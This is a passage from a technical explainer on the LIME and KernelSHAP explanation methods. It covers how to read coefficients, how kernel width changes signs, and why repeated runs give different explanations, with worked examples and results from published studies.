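The denominator in KernelSHAP's weight formula is zero for the full input and the empty one, so their weights are infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the model exactly on both, which makes the contributions add up to the output minus the baseline. The other weights are symmetrical. With ten parts, a mask that keeps nine and a mask that keeps one both have a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has 0.0014. LIME's default weights for images are 0.98 for the mask that keeps nine parts, 0.02 for the one that keeps one, and 0.50 for the one that keeps five. KernelSHAP gives nearly empty inputs as much weight as nearly complete ones, so it isn't local in the sense that LIME is meant to be.

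Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that KernelSHAP, unlike LIME, doesn't use bins for tabular data. For a linear model, it gives each feature a contribution equal to the feature's slope times the difference between the instance's value and the average value. In the lending example, the average age across the samples is 42.75, so an applicant of 41 gets −1.75 for age and one of 43 gets 0.25, compared with LIME's −9 and 7. KernelSHAP also gives zero to a feature the model uses if the instance has exactly the average value, but the contribution changes gradually around that point instead of jumping at the edge of a bin.

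The sum requirement suits a user who must account for the whole gap between a prediction and a baseline, such as a lender itemising a credit score. LIME can't meet it for tables, because every instance in the same combination of bins gets the same surrogate output, even when their predictions differ. But Shapley values that add up correctly are still averages, which is why "bad" has a negative value in "not bad" although adding it to "not" raised the score.

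### Reading a sign, a size and a ranking

A positive sign means that the model's output tended to be higher in perturbed samples with the part on than in those with it off, after allowing for the other parts. The sign doesn't show how removing the part from the instance would change the output. With equal weights, "bad" has a coefficient of −0.05, but deleting it from "not bad" lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4. In a table, the sign applies to the bin, so "age 42 to 55: positive" means that the model tended to score this age group higher than the other groups combined, not that older applicants score higher. Some signs depend on the kernel width.

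A coefficient's size is the estimated average difference in the model's output when the part is present rather than replaced, in the output's own units. For an additive image model, it's also the amount that the patch contributed relative to its replacement value. For most other models, a coefficient of 0.2 does not mean that the part supplied 0.2 of the prediction, and coefficients of 0.2 and 0.1 don't show that one part mattered twice as much as the other. Comparing sizes between explanations is even riskier. Indispensable patches could each have a coefficient of 0.25 in a photograph with three of them and 0.5 in a photograph with two.

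A factor that applies to every part, such as the 1.36 for linear text models, changes the sizes of the coefficients but not their ranking. But the multipliers for table columns differ, so even a linear model's columns can be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the lender's model adds 1 point per year of age and 2 points per year at the current address, and the bracketed difference in the formula is 25.7 for age and 3 for the address. Age then ranks far above the address, at 25.7 to 6, although a year at the same address adds twice as many points as a year of age. The ranking correctly shows which bin sets this applicant further apart from others, but it would be wrong to use it to decide which additional year would help more.

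Rankings also depend on how LIME divides the input. If one patch adds 0.4 to an additive model's output and another adds 0.3, the first ranks higher. But if the segmentation splits the first patch into halves that contribute equally, each half gets 0.2 and the second patch ranks highest. A ranking therefore applies to these particular segments and is only weak evidence about the importance of the objects they belong to.

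A direct test is better for any claim about what the model would have predicted without a part. Switching off one word or patch in the original and running the model once gives the exact effect of that change. Testing the ten highest-ranked parts takes ten model calls, a small addition to the thousands that LIME has already made. In the restaurant review, this test would show that "food" is not needed for the prediction. It would not show that the three words can replace each other, which LIME's positive coefficients suggest, so the two methods are useful together.

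### Why a coefficient is not a causal claim about the world

LIME's coefficients are causal in one narrow sense, because LIME changes the model's input and records how the output changes. In a medical model, for example, they describe how the prediction changes when someone edits a patient's record, but the patient's health may depend on entirely different things.

Suppose a model estimates fever from room temperature and a skin thermometer whose reading rises with both body heat and room heat. A good model will subtract the room temperature from the reading, so a warm room will get a negative coefficient even if room temperature and fever are unrelated in the data. Statisticians call room temperature a suppressor variable in this case, because its only role is to remove noise from another variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that LIME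 can give suppressor variables non-zero importance. The coefficient correctly describes the model, but a reader who takes it as a medical finding would conclude that warm rooms protect against fever.

A column that is correlated with the outcome can also mislead. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals treated those patients fastest. LIME would presumably give asthma a negative coefficient for such a model, which would help a developer catch the problem before a hospital used the predictions to decide who can wait. But the coefficient would not be evidence that asthma protects patients. Finding out how asthma affects the risk of death requires data on the treatment each patient received, and LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

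## How near is local: the kernel width

The kernel width sets what "local" means in a LIME explanation, and it can also determine whether a part appears to count for or against a prediction. In the worked example of the review "not bad", the weight factor q for each missing word is close to 1 for a wide kernel and close to 0 for a narrow one. Varying q in the formulas from that example gives:

| q | Kernel width ν | "not" | "bad" | Surrogate's output for "not bad" | Weighted R² |
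|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| near 0 | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | near 1 |

The model and the review are the same in every row, yet "bad" goes from counting slightly against the review to clearly in its favour. Its coefficient is a weighted average of its effect when "not" is present, 0.3, and its effect when "not" is absent, −0.4. At q = 1 the two effects have equal weight, so the coefficient is −0.05. At q = 0.75 the negative effect has three quarters of the weight of the positive one, and the two cancel. As q approaches 0, the coefficient approaches 0.3.

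The values at both ends of the table are easy to interpret. The value −0.05 is the average effect of "bad" on the score over all the texts that can be made from the review's words. The value 0.3 is how much the score would fall if someone deleted "bad" from this review. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) identifies the same two extremes for any number of parts, provided that the fit has an intercept, has no ridge penalty and uses every mask. A very wide kernel gives each part its Banzhaf value, and a vanishingly narrow one gives the change from removing that part alone. The zero at q = 0.75 is harder to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores "bad".

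The coefficient of "bad" is so close to zero that a small change in kernel width can flip its sign. For two parts (d = 2), the library's default formula for tables, 0.75√d, gives a coefficient of 0.03. The formula 0.75d, which some papers mistakenly use instead, gives −0.01.

The width matters in this example because the two words interact. If adding "bad" always changed the score by the same amount, the weighted average change would equal that amount whatever the width.

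### Why a very narrow kernel fails in practice

In the table, the surrogate's output gets closer to the model's as the kernel width shrinks. The calculation uses every mask, including those that remove a single word. LIME's random samples for tabular data and images seldom include such near neighbours, so the apparent advantage of narrow kernels may not carry over to them.

For tabular data, we can translate the width into something easier to picture. Under the default weights, a column's limit coefficient describes its effect in rows where each of the other columns has left the instance's bin with a certain probability, and the width fixes that probability. For ten numeric columns with four bins each, and leaving out the unaltered instance, it works out as follows:

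| Kernel width ν | Share of other columns outside the instance's bin | Total weight of 5,000 sampled rows |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 75% | 5,000 |
| 2.37 (default) | 73% | about 2,590 |
| 1.19 (half the default) | 68% | about 390 |
| 0.67 | 50% | about 5 |
| 0.39 | 10% | about 0.01 |

The default is therefore almost as global as using no proximity weights. To keep even half of the other columns unchanged, a user would have to cut the width to 0.67, and the 5,000 rows would then have about the same total weight as five copies of the instance. The ridge penalty, which barely matters at the default width, would shrink the coefficients by roughly 40%. At a width of 0.39, the unaltered instance has nearly all the weight. The effect of a column can't be estimated from a single point, so the penalty shrinks every coefficient almost to zero.

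Images have the same problem. For a photograph with fifty patches, cutting the kernel width from the default of 0.25 to 0.05 leaves the 999 altered images with a total weight of about 0.06.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue for dropping the ridge penalty and using ordinary least squares. Ridge regression helps when the data are noisy, but a black-box model's outputs are exact, so the penalty only distorts the slope, most of all at small widths. Ordinary least squares removes this shrinkage, but few nearby samples still carry weight, so the coefficients vary more from run to run. If fewer samples than parts have any real weight, least squares may not have a unique solution.

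For a text or image, a user who wants the explanation that LIME approaches as the kernel narrows can compute it exactly without LIME, by removing one part at a time from the original and measuring how the prediction changes.

### Coefficients that vanish at one particular width

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that changing the kernel width can remove a feature from LIME's explanation of a linear model. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, with 10,000 samples per run, the second coefficient fell to about zero. The first stayed clearly above zero, so the kernel was not too narrow to fit anything.

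The cancellation comes from how this version of LIME weights its samples. It draws each column from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the weights fall with the actual distance from the instance's value ξ. After weighting, the samples form a bell curve whose centre lies between ξ and μ. A narrow kernel keeps the centre near ξ, and a wide one lets it move towards μ. For a linear model, the coefficient is the slope times the difference between the weighted average of the column inside the instance's bin and the average outside it. When the centre of the bell curve sits exactly in the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. If m is the midpoint of the bin, this happens at

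$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi - m}{m - \mu}$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the midpoint lies between the instance and the column's mean, so not every column can vanish.

Suppose a column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instance's value of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. If the model's slope is 10, the limit coefficients are:

| Kernel width ν | Coefficient |
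|---|---|
| infinite | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −1.9 |

Because the instance is near the top of its bin, the samples just above the bin dominate the outside average when the kernel is narrow, and being in the bin looks like having a low value. When the kernel is wide, the many samples below the bin dominate instead. A model that rises steadily with x can thus get a positive, zero or negative coefficient, depending on the kernel width.

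Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this result doesn't carry over to the library's default weights. By default, a value outside the instance's bin reduces the weight by the same factor wherever it lies, so changing the width doesn't favour the values above the bin over those below it. For a linear model, the limit coefficients don't depend on the width. The paper's formulas imply the same for any model that adds up separate contributions from each column. Changing the number of bins can still make a coefficient vanish.

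Once columns interact, the width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on a wine dataset and ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths, with 1,000 samples per run. The coefficient of one of the first four columns changed sign as the width grew. They call this worrying because such a column could well be among the top few that a user sees. They advise using large widths, where the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default satisfactory.

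They also state that all coefficients tend to zero as the width shrinks. This can't hold for the limit coefficients in general, because their result for linear models gives the same non-zero values at every width. Their experiment did show coefficients near zero at tiny widths, probably because they left the ridge penalty at its default, and it dominates the fit when the sample weights are close to zero. The near-zero coefficients are therefore a reason to avoid tiny widths with 1,000 samples, but not evidence that the model is flat close to the instance.

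### How often signs change on real data

Amoukou and Brunel measured the effect of kernel width on the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 variables. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the other 200 at two kernel widths. One was the median distance between pairs of applicants, a common rule of thumb, and the other was half of that. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients and considerably changed the size of many others.

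Halving the width raises every weight to the fourth power, so a weight of 0.5 drops to 0.06, although Amoukou and Brunel describe the change of width as slight. Some of the sign changes may also be sampling noise in coefficients close to zero, and comparing two runs at the same width would have shown how many. Still, both widths are reasonable choices, so two careful analysts could give an applicant opposite answers about whether a variable helped or hurt.

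The choice of kernel width affects some explanations more than others. In a synthetic example from *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), a strip of one class lies between two regions of another, and only the horizontal position matters. For a point deep inside an outer region, LIME's coefficients were much the same at widths of 1 and 2. For points near the edges of the strip, where the model's output changes quickly, the coefficient of the horizontal position differed greatly between the two widths. In lending, those points would be borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

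### Centring on the decision boundary instead

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that adjusting the width addresses the wrong problem. They trained a random forest on half-moons, a standard test set in which two classes form interlocking crescents, and used LIME to draw a straight boundary for each of three scattered points. The forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's lines all had slopes close to that of the best single line through the whole dataset, because features that matter everywhere obscured those that matter locally. For one point, LIME's line sloped upwards where the nearby boundary sloped downwards.

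Their remedy searches outwards from the instance in growing spheres until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class. It then draws samples evenly from a sphere around that point, rather than around the instance, and fits the surrogate to them. These samples are likely to include both classes, so the surrogate can learn which way the nearest boundary runs.

Laugel and colleagues compared this method with default LIME and with LIME using a width they tuned for each dataset. They used AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, to score how well each surrogate reproduced the forest's classes in a small sphere around the instance. On the four real datasets, the sphere's radius was 5% of the distance from the instance to the farthest row.

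| Dataset | Default LIME | LIME, tuned width | Boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons, tuning the width closed almost the whole gap. On the real datasets it gained at most 0.03, and on tennis it lost 0.02. With two columns, many samples fall near any instance, so a narrower kernel still leaves enough to fit the linear model, but with more columns few samples are that close. This is consistent with the weights calculated above for a table with ten columns.

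The comparison favours boundary sampling to some extent, because the score measures how well a surrogate separates the classes, which is what that method optimises. The method also answers a different question, which is what separates the instance from the nearest case with a different outcome. This suits a rejected applicant who wants to know what would have made the difference. It is less suitable for explaining why a model gives a patient a 0.95 probability of flu rather than 0.85, since the boundary may be far away. The method also requires choosing a width, the radius of the sphere around the boundary point, which Laugel and colleagues set to 0.3.

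### OptiLIME: choosing a fidelity and accepting the width

Visani and colleagues let the user set the R² that the surrogate must reach, then search for the widest kernel that achieves it. They reason that a straight line fits a smooth curve less well over a longer stretch, so R² should fall as the kernel widens. Run-to-run stability should rise, because a slope is easier to estimate from points that are spread out. Of the kernels that reach the required R², the widest should therefore give the most stable explanation.

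The OptiLIME paper tested the effect of kernel width on a toy model with one input, a polynomial fitted to 20 points from the curve x·sin(x) + 10. As the width increased, R² fell steadily and a stability index based on repeated runs rose, with some random variation in each. Since R² is noisy, OptiLIME finds the width by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next width to try.

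In a realistic test, Visani and colleagues explained two predictions of a model that estimates the risk of death over twenty years. The data came from NHANES I, an American health survey, and covered 14,407 people and 79 features. With a required R² of 0.9, the search took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for the other on a laptop. The coefficient for an extra year of age was 3.56 for the 65-year-old and 0.79 for the 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel and was less stable, which they attribute to the model being more non-linear there. They suggest lowering the required R² for more stability, but warn that this makes the explanation more global.

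OptiLIME improves on an unexplained default by making the trade-off visible. But the user still has to choose the required R², and the explanation can depend on that choice. In the "not bad" example, the coefficient of "bad" is 0.24 when the required R² is 0.9, 0.04 when it is 0.5, and −0.02 when it is 0.4.

R² also doesn't always fall with the width. Suppose a model's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold two kernel widths from the instance, and the samples lie evenly on both sides. A straight line then captures only 13% of the weighted variance. Widening the kernel raises this share towards 64%, because the jump moves closer to the middle of the weighted samples. No width reaches 0.9. Decision trees consist entirely of such jumps, and so did the boosted trees in the NHANES test, although a model with hundreds of small jumps can look smooth from a distance. (Visani and colleagues also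 write the kernel as exp(−D²/kw), so their width of 0.3 for the toy model corresponds to a ν of 0.39.)

### Is there a principled rule?

Researchers have no generally accepted rule for choosing the kernel width. *BayLIME* (2020) says the best available strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense, but concedes that this invites bias. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), which proposes another measure of local importance, reports no widely accepted criterion for setting the width when the true structure is unknown. *Green LIME* (2025) says the choice is still under discussion, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos still listed the width among LIME's hard-to-tune settings in 2026.

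The existing advice is contradictory. Garreau and von Luxburg favour large widths because the coefficients are steadier there. In the simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, smaller widths recovered the structure built into the data more clearly. Both can be right, because an average effect is easier to estimate reliably with a wide kernel than a local effect is with a narrow one. Poyiadzi, Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, identify a more basic problem. Surrogate methods build their neighbourhoods in many different ways, often without a clear statement of what the explanation is for. There is no correct width for a rule to find until the user has decided on that purpose.

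A user can report the explanation at a range of widths. This takes almost no extra computing time, because the model's outputs don't depend on the width. A user who keeps the perturbed samples and their outputs can refit the surrogate at ten widths without calling the model again. Reusing the samples also keeps random differences between draws from being mistaken for effects of the width. *BayLIME* condenses such a comparison into one number, the typical change in the explanation relative to the change in width over many random pairs of widths. The coefficients at each width are more useful to readers, along with the total weight of the samples, which shows at which widths the fit starts to have too little data.

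For "not bad", with every mask used once, half the default table width, the default and double the default give these coefficients:

| Kernel width ν | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 2.12 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

An analyst could safely report that "not" raises the score, and that the effect of "bad" depends on how much of the review remains. A coefficient that changes sign like this is a good reason to look for an interaction. Deleting "bad" from the full review, and then from a version without "not", would reveal the interaction in three extra model calls.

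## Why repeated runs give different explanations

Later experiments cast doubt on the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that the proximity weights make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Two runs with the same instance, model and settings can produce explanations that list different features, and the weights can make the noise worse. Knab and colleagues point out that a user who sees an explanation change can't tell which part of the process caused it, and so loses confidence in the black-box model as well as in LIME.

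### How much the explanations vary

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case. Each run drew 1,000 perturbed samples and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed from run to run.

They also ran LIME 20 times on each of four instances and compared every pair of runs. The table gives the average Jaccard index (shared features divided by all distinct features) for the top feature alone, the top two, and so on:

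| Features compared | Breast cancer case | Point on a test function | Sepsis patient 1 | Sepsis patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The index in the first row is the share of pairs of runs that agree on the most important feature. That share was 61% for the breast cancer case, but the second row shows that the same two features always led the list, in varying order. The sepsis explanations were much less stable, with two runs agreeing on the most important feature only about a third of the time. The model in that case was a neural network that read 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, which LIME treated as 600 separate features.

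These runs used a fifth of the library's default number of samples for tabular data, so LIME's explanations would be more stable with the default settings. The Jaccard index is also a stricter measure than the cosine similarity that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used, which was at least 0.980 in their tests. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest coefficients and hardly changes when two small ones swap places, while the Jaccard index falls whenever one feature replaces another above the cut-off, however small their coefficients.

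### Noise from a limited number of samples

A black-box model normally returns the same output for the same input, so explanations differ between runs because LIME draws its masks at random. In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" raises the score by 0.3 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. If all samples count equally and half of them keep "not", the coefficient of "bad" is −0.05. But in a run of 20 samples, 12 could easily keep "not". If that share is the same with and without "bad", the coefficient becomes 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.02, and "bad" appears to count in favour of the review.

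If the model just added up a contribution from each word, ordinary least squares would return the same coefficients for any sufficiently varied set of masks. The variation between runs therefore depends on how badly the linear surrogate fits, as well as on the number of samples. In tabular data, rows with the same mask can also have different outputs, which adds more variation.

For an image, where each patch is on in half of the samples, the standard error of a coefficient (its typical distance from the limit coefficient) is roughly

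$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

if all samples have equal weight. Here n is the number of samples and s is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. If s is 0.1, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.006 and 4,000 samples give 0.003. Gaining one more decimal place takes 100 times as many samples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a guarantee with the same dependence for a variant of LIME. In the limit, that variant is equivalent to SmoothGrad, a method that averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input.

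### Near-ties between features

A small error in the coefficients can visibly change an explanation, because LIME usually shows only the top few parts. Suppose two patches have limit coefficients of 0.20 and 0.18, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. The estimates will be in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. If the explanation includes only one of the two patches, those runs will show the wrong one.

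The test function of Zhou and colleagues, 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅, illustrates this. At the chosen point, x₁ and x₂ have almost equal effects, as do x₄ and x₅. Agreement drops when the list has two features, which puts the cut-off between x₁ and x₂, and again when it has four, which puts the cut-off between x₄ and x₅. With five features, agreement is automatic because the function has only five variables.

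Selecting features with the Lasso makes near-ties more harmful. At each step, the Lasso adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the surrogate's remaining errors. A wrong early choice changes those errors and so affects every later choice. Zhou and colleagues also cite research showing that the Lasso tends to pick irrelevant features early.

### How weights add noise

Unequal weights reduce the number of samples that effectively contribute to the fit. A common estimate of this effective number is

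$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, n, if all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight. For 5,000 samples from a table with ten numeric columns, it is about 4,900 at the default kernel width, 3,800 at half that width, and 260 at a width of 0.67. An explanation with 260 effective samples is more than four times as noisy as one with 4,900. Giving distant samples less weight makes the explanation more local but, contrary to what the 2016 paper suggested, doesn't protect it from sampling noise.

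### When the ridge penalty takes over

The sample weights can also all be too small, even if they are equal. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute LIME's instability mainly to this. When the weights are tiny, fitting the samples better barely reduces the loss, while shrinking the coefficients noticeably reduces the ridge penalty. The penalty then pushes every coefficient close to zero.

For instance, if a photograph has fifty patches, the distance between masks is Euclidean, and the kernel width is 1, a sample with 25 patches off has a weight of exp(−25/2), or about 0.0000037. A thousand such samples have a total weight of about 0.004, while the penalty is 1. Ignoring the unaltered photograph, the penalty would shrink a coefficient of 0.4 to about 0.0004.

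Tan and colleagues tested LIME on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with ten random seeds per photograph. With their width parameter σ at 0.25, the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the proximity weights made LIME clearly more stable at small widths. Removing only the penalty helped a little, because the regression no longer had a stable solution when nearly all the weights were close to zero.

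An index of 0.4 is only a little above chance. If a photograph has 40 patches, two random selections of 20 share ten on average, which gives an index of 0.33. The overlap is this low because of how LIME weights the altered images. Under the paper's formula with σ = 0.25, each missing patch divides an image's weight by almost nine million, so the image with the fewest missing patches outweighs nearly all the others combined. The ridge fit then gives the same tiny coefficient to every patch missing from that image and almost nothing to the rest. In another run, a different image has the fewest missing patches, so the list of patches is different.

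The library doesn't behave this way by default. Tan and colleagues used its default width for images, 0.25, but replaced its default cosine distance with Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, an image with half its patches turned off keeps a weight of 0.50, so the penalty hardly matters.

The default ridge penalty also has little effect on tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model 100 times, with 5,000 samples per run and a kernel width of 10. The coefficients looked the same with a penalty of 1 as with no penalty, and only a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them. A dominant ridge penalty can therefore explain instability when the kernel is very narrow or its width doesn't suit the distance, but not the ordinary noise at default settings.

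### How many samples are enough

Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem on the limit coefficients of tabular LIME includes a number of samples that guarantees a chosen precision. For a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, it requires

$$n \ge \frac{2^{15}\, d^7 p^8\, e^{2/\nu^2} \log(8d/\eta)}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{p} + \left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

Here d is the number of columns, p the number of bins per column and ν the kernel width. With that many samples, the probability that the coefficients, taken together, differ from their limits by ε or more is at most η. The term cᵈ is the average proximity weight of a perturbed sample. Because it enters to the fourth power, low weights steeply increase the number of samples required. For ten columns, halving the default kernel width reduces the average weight from 0.52 to 0.08 and multiplies the required number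 of samples by about 5,400.

This number is sufficient but far larger than necessary. For ten columns with four bins each, the default kernel width, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁰ samples. Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments matched the theory closely with a few thousand samples. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak for narrow kernels and advise taking as many samples as possible. Garreau and Mardaoui report the same weakness in their bound for images, which grows with d⁷ and e^(4/ν²). At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. These formulas show what makes LIME converge slowly, but finding out how noisy an explanation is requires measuring it.

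### LIME and KernelSHAP on the same predictions

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured the noise of LIME and KernelSHAP on a random forest. The forest was trained on UCI Adult, a 1994 census dataset, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each method explained the predictions for the same 120 people. LIME used 5,000 perturbed samples and five repeats, with binning off, and KernelSHAP used three repeats.

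Across the 12 columns, the median rank correlation between repeats was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The median overlap of the top three columns was 1.00 for both, so the noise mostly reordered less important columns. Age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.0044 between LIME runs and 0.0009 between KernelSHAP runs.

Patel then compared this noise with the effect of binning ages. The forest stayed the same, but Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before passing it to the forest. The bins either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. The table gives the median change in the age attribution after binning, divided by the median change from rerunning the same explainer on the original ages. A value below 1 means the change from binning was smaller than the noise.

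| Age bins | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 3.23 | 59.43 |
| 5, equal width | 0.59 | 9.06 |
| 10, equal width | 0.06 | 3.43 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.15 | 17.02 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.10 | 2.38 |

Binning age changed LIME's explanation by more than the noise between runs in only two of the six conditions, and in only one when Patel measured age's share of the total attribution instead of its raw coefficient. Without measuring the noise, a researcher might have reported all six changes as effects of binning. However, Patel compared original and binned ages using the same random samples, but measured the noise between runs with different samples. Binning may therefore have had a real effect in the other conditions that was too small to notice when comparing two ordinary runs.

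The study covers one dataset, one model and changes to one column. KernelSHAP also used 60,000 model evaluations per explanation (1,500 masks on each of 40 background rows), compared with LIME's 5,000. Twelve times as many samples would cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5, which would close most of the fivefold gap. KernelSHAP's larger response to binning may come partly from its sum requirement, which forces any change in the output to appear in some column's attribution, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it.

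LIME's runs agreed on the top three columns, even though its local linear model left almost half of the variance in the original model's outputs unexplained (median weighted R² of 0.545).

### Two stability indices

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores from 0 to 100 that a user can calculate by running LIME several times on one instance.

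The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently the runs select the same features. It is the fraction of selected features that two runs share, averaged over all pairs of runs. If two runs select age, income and debt, and a third selects age, income and rent, the three pairs share 3, 2 and 2 features out of 3, which gives a VSI of 78 out of 100.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether the coefficients agree between runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and calculates the percentage of pairs of runs in which the intervals for the same feature overlap. Suppose three runs give intervals for income of 0.26 to 0.34, 0.29 to 0.37, and 0.40 to 0.48. Only one of the three pairs overlaps, so income scores 33. The CSI is the average of these scores across features.

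The CSI can be high even when the coefficients are imprecise. With fewer samples the coefficients vary more, but their intervals also widen, so they still overlap. Correctly calculated intervals from two runs fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, regardless of the number of samples. The CSI is more useful for detecting uneven weights. Its interval formula divides by the number of samples drawn rather than the effective number, so when a narrow kernel makes the weights uneven, the intervals are too short and often don't overlap. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs measures noise more directly.

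Visani and colleagues tested their two stability indices on a credit risk model with 20 features, trained on Italian loan data. They ran LIME ten times with each of two settings for one applicant who was a good payer. The explanations were consistent with one setting but differed on every run with the other, which had a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation faithful. They later used both indices to measure stability in OptiLIME.

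### S-LIME: sampling until the order is settled

Running LIME with more samples is the simplest repair, but the user has to know how many are enough. S-LIME tests this while it selects features. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates, whose average products with the surrogate's remaining errors are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂. It calculates

$$z = \frac{\hat c_1 - \hat c_2}{\sqrt{2v/n}}$$

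where v is the variance, across samples, of the difference between the two products. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the current run and a hypothetical repeat, since the aim is for a repeat to choose the same feature. If z is above a threshold z_α, which is 1.645 for a 5% risk of error, S-LIME accepts the feature. Otherwise, it estimates that it needs n(z_α/z)² samples, draws more and starts the selection again.

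Suppose that after 1,000 samples the candidates score 0.050 and 0.048, and v is 0.01. Then z is 0.45, and S-LIME needs about 13,500 samples. Halving the gap between the scores would quadruple that number. If two features were equally important, S-LIME would keep sampling forever, so the user sets a maximum number of samples.

For the four instances in the table of Jaccard indices, S-LIME raised agreement to 1.00 for almost every feature count. The exceptions were the top five features for the breast cancer case (0.85), the top four for the first sepsis patient (0.89), and the top four and top five for the second (0.96 and 0.78). In the breast cancer case, two features had nearly the same local effect, and the maximum of 10,000 samples was not enough to separate them reliably.

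Zhou and colleagues gave ordinary LIME 1,000 samples but allowed S-LIME up to 10,000 for the breast cancer case and the test function, and up to 100,000 for the sepsis patients. They did not run ordinary LIME with as many samples, which would probably have made it much steadier too. S-LIME's advantage is that it detects when extra samples are needed. At a tenth of a cent per model call, 100,000 samples would cost $100 for one explanation. S-LIME's test also covers only which features enter the local model and in what order, so a selected feature's coefficient can still be noisy.

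### BayLIME and BayesLIME: priors and uncertainty intervals

BayLIME replaces the ridge regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the samples with a prior, a value the user expects for each coefficient before seeing them. When the weighted masks are uncorrelated, the result is

$$\beta = \frac{S\,\hat\beta + \lambda\,\beta_{\text{prior}}}{S+\lambda}$$

where β̂ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, S measures how much information the samples provide about it (the same quantity as in the ridge formula), and λ is the strength of the prior. LIME's usual ridge penalty is the special case with a prior of zero.

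With S and λ both 500 and a prior of 0.10, two runs that would have given coefficients of 0.42 and 0.38 give 0.26 and 0.24 instead. The difference between them has halved, but both are now much further from 0.40. This method needs no extra model calls, but its accuracy depends on a good prior. A prior based on knowledge of the subject may be wrong, because the coefficient describes the model, and the model may have learned something the user doesn't expect.

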